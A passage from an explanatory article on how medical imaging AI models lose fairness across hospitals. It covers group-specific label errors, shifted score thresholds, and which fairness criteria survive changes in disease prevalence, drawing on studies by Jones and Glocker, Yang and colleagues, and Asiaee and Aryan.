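| Accuracy at B | 78% | 89.4% | 11.4 points |

The gap grows by 9 points because sun damage is more common among B's older patients. Something like this may have happened in Colombia, where older women had more actinic keratosis than in the United States. But Schrouff and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gap this explained. They could do so by reweighting the Colombian patients in each age group to match the US mix of conditions, then recalculating the gap.

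Yang and colleagues report that the shift's unequal effect on different groups was a significant part of the gap in every setting they decomposed. By the identity, a gap can change only if the two groups' errors change by different amounts. The decomposition therefore shows that the shift affected women more than men in Boston, but not what had changed in the women's X-rays. Camera settings, the diseases present or the way radiologists described them could all be responsible.

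### Labels that are less accurate for one group

Jones and Glocker tested this mechanism in a controlled experiment. They used 11 combinations of a medical image collection and a way to split its patients into two groups. In each, they randomly relabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on the original labels.

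The damage depended on how easily a model could tell from an image which group a person belonged to. Jones and Glocker measured this by training a classifier to predict the group and calculating its AUROC. For sex, the AUROC was 0.64 in photographs of the retina and 0.98 or higher in chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to tell apart, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

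The explanation follows from a formula for what the model learns:

P(sick | image) = Σ P(sick | image, group) · P(group | image)

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a certain shadow means disease in 60% of patients. In the mislabelled group, a quarter of these cases are missing from the records, so the apparent risk is 45%. A model that recognizes the group will learn 45% and answer "healthy" for its members. If the model can't tell the groups apart and the mislabelled group makes up 30% of patients, it learns 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5% for everyone and still answers "sick". The correct labels of the larger group protect the smaller one.

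Such errors can make a model seem to get worse when it moves to another hospital. At Hospital A, where the test labels contain the same mistakes, the model that answers "healthy" appears to misdiagnose 45% of these patients. At a hospital with accurate labels, it misdiagnoses 60% of them. Its accuracy for the group seems to have fallen by 15 points, although the group's patients and images are the same and the model was always this inaccurate.

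The experiment shows the mechanism, but the researchers added the label errors themselves. Real label errors are rarely random, and their frequency is usually unknown, so we can't tell from the results how much of any real gap between groups comes from them.

Jones and Glocker also tested methods that remove demographic information from a model's features. They used three kinds of bias, including bad labels, and scored the models on unbiased data. The methods improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without harming the other when the groups were easy to tell apart, but substantially reduced accuracy for both when the groups were hard to tell apart. This fits the result from Yang and colleagues, who found a benefit mainly in chest X-rays, which reveal age, sex and race very clearly. Their rule may therefore not apply to every kind of medical image.

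Jones and Glocker also prove that if the test data contain the same bias as the training data, a method that removes demographic information ordinary training would have used also loses information that helps predict the recorded label. A developer who tests such a method on held-out data from Hospital A should therefore expect it to perform no better than ordinary training, and possibly worse, even if it would help at Hospital B.

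### One threshold for scores that moved differently

A model moved to a new hospital can still rank the patients within each group correctly, yet make more errors because the scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Suppose the model gives each X-ray a "no finding" score, and the scores of sick patients follow a normal distribution. The threshold is set so that 10% of sick women and 10% of sick men wrongly get a "no finding" result. At the new hospital, all women's scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations and all men's by 0.05. With the same threshold, the error rate rises to 14.0% for sick women and 10.9% for sick men. These increases of 4.0 and 0.9 points are close to what Yang and colleagues found in Boston, so a small difference in how far each group's scores shift would be enough to produce their result.

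In their preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the rise in false "no finding" results to a shift in the model's operating point, the combination of error rates that a threshold produces. To check whether the threshold is the whole problem, an evaluator can plot a separate ROC curve for each sex at each hospital. If the women's curve is the same at both hospitals and only the operating point has moved, a new threshold would restore the original error rates. If the curve itself is lower, the model has become worse at separating sick women from healthy ones, and no threshold can fully restore its performance.

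The choice of threshold adds another uncertainty, because the researchers picked the one with the highest F1 score separately for each dataset. If they picked a new one for the Boston data, MIMIC-CXR, the threshold changed along with the scores. About 40% of the images in MIMIC-CXR are labelled "no finding", compared with 10% in CheXpert. When a label is more common, the highest F1 score usually comes from applying it more freely, which also produces more false "no finding" results, so part of the rise for both sexes could come from the new threshold instead of a decline in the model. The role of a shared threshold in this case is therefore an inference, although the arithmetic behind it is certain.

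### Which fairness criteria survive a change in prevalence

Disease can also become more common in one group but not another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out how this affects a fixed model. They treat the change as label shift that can differ between groups, assuming that sick patients in each group look the same as before, and so do healthy ones.

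The model's sensitivity and false positive rate therefore stay the same within each group, so equalized odds still holds after the shift. But the share of patients flagged, sensitivity · π + false positive rate · (1 − π), changes with the prevalence π.

Here is the model with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% again, with two groups that start with the same prevalence:

| | Both groups at A | Group 1 at B | Group 2 at B |
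|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 26% | 26% | 14% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 69% | 32% |

At Hospital A, the model satisfies all three criteria: equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity (alarms are equally reliable in each group). At Hospital B, it satisfies only equalized odds. An auditor who checks error rates would correctly report no change, while one who checks the share of patients flagged would correctly report a new gap of 12 points between the groups.

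Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if

(change in π₁) · (sensitivity₁ − false positive rate₁) = (change in π₂) · (sensitivity₂ − false positive rate₂)

In the example, the terms in the second brackets are equal, so the prevalence would have to change by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Real changes will rarely match this exactly. Elsewhere in the paper, Asiaee and Aryan write that it is enough for both prevalences to change by the same ratio, but in general this claim contradicts their own theorem.

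Their simulations match the formulas' predictions. The gap in equalized odds stayed at about 3 points however much the prevalence changed, while the gap in demographic parity grew from nearly zero to more than 20 points. Because they constructed the data to satisfy their assumption, the simulations don't show how often it holds in practice.

They also propose a way to restore demographic parity without labels from the new place. The method estimates each group's new prevalence from unlabelled data, corrects the model's probabilities and sets a separate threshold for each group. In one simulation, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.0 and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Separate thresholds without the corrected probabilities reduced the gap almost as much, to 2.3 points. But equalized odds was the only criterion that still held after the shift, and the method increased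 its gap from 2.9 points to about 15. A hospital therefore has to decide which criterion it wants to meet before using the method.

Equalized odds is the safer choice if only prevalence changes. But the photographs from Colombia differed from those from the United States even among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. The theorem assumes that such differences are absent, so it would not have applied to the skin model even if the model had satisfied equalized odds perfectly in the United States.
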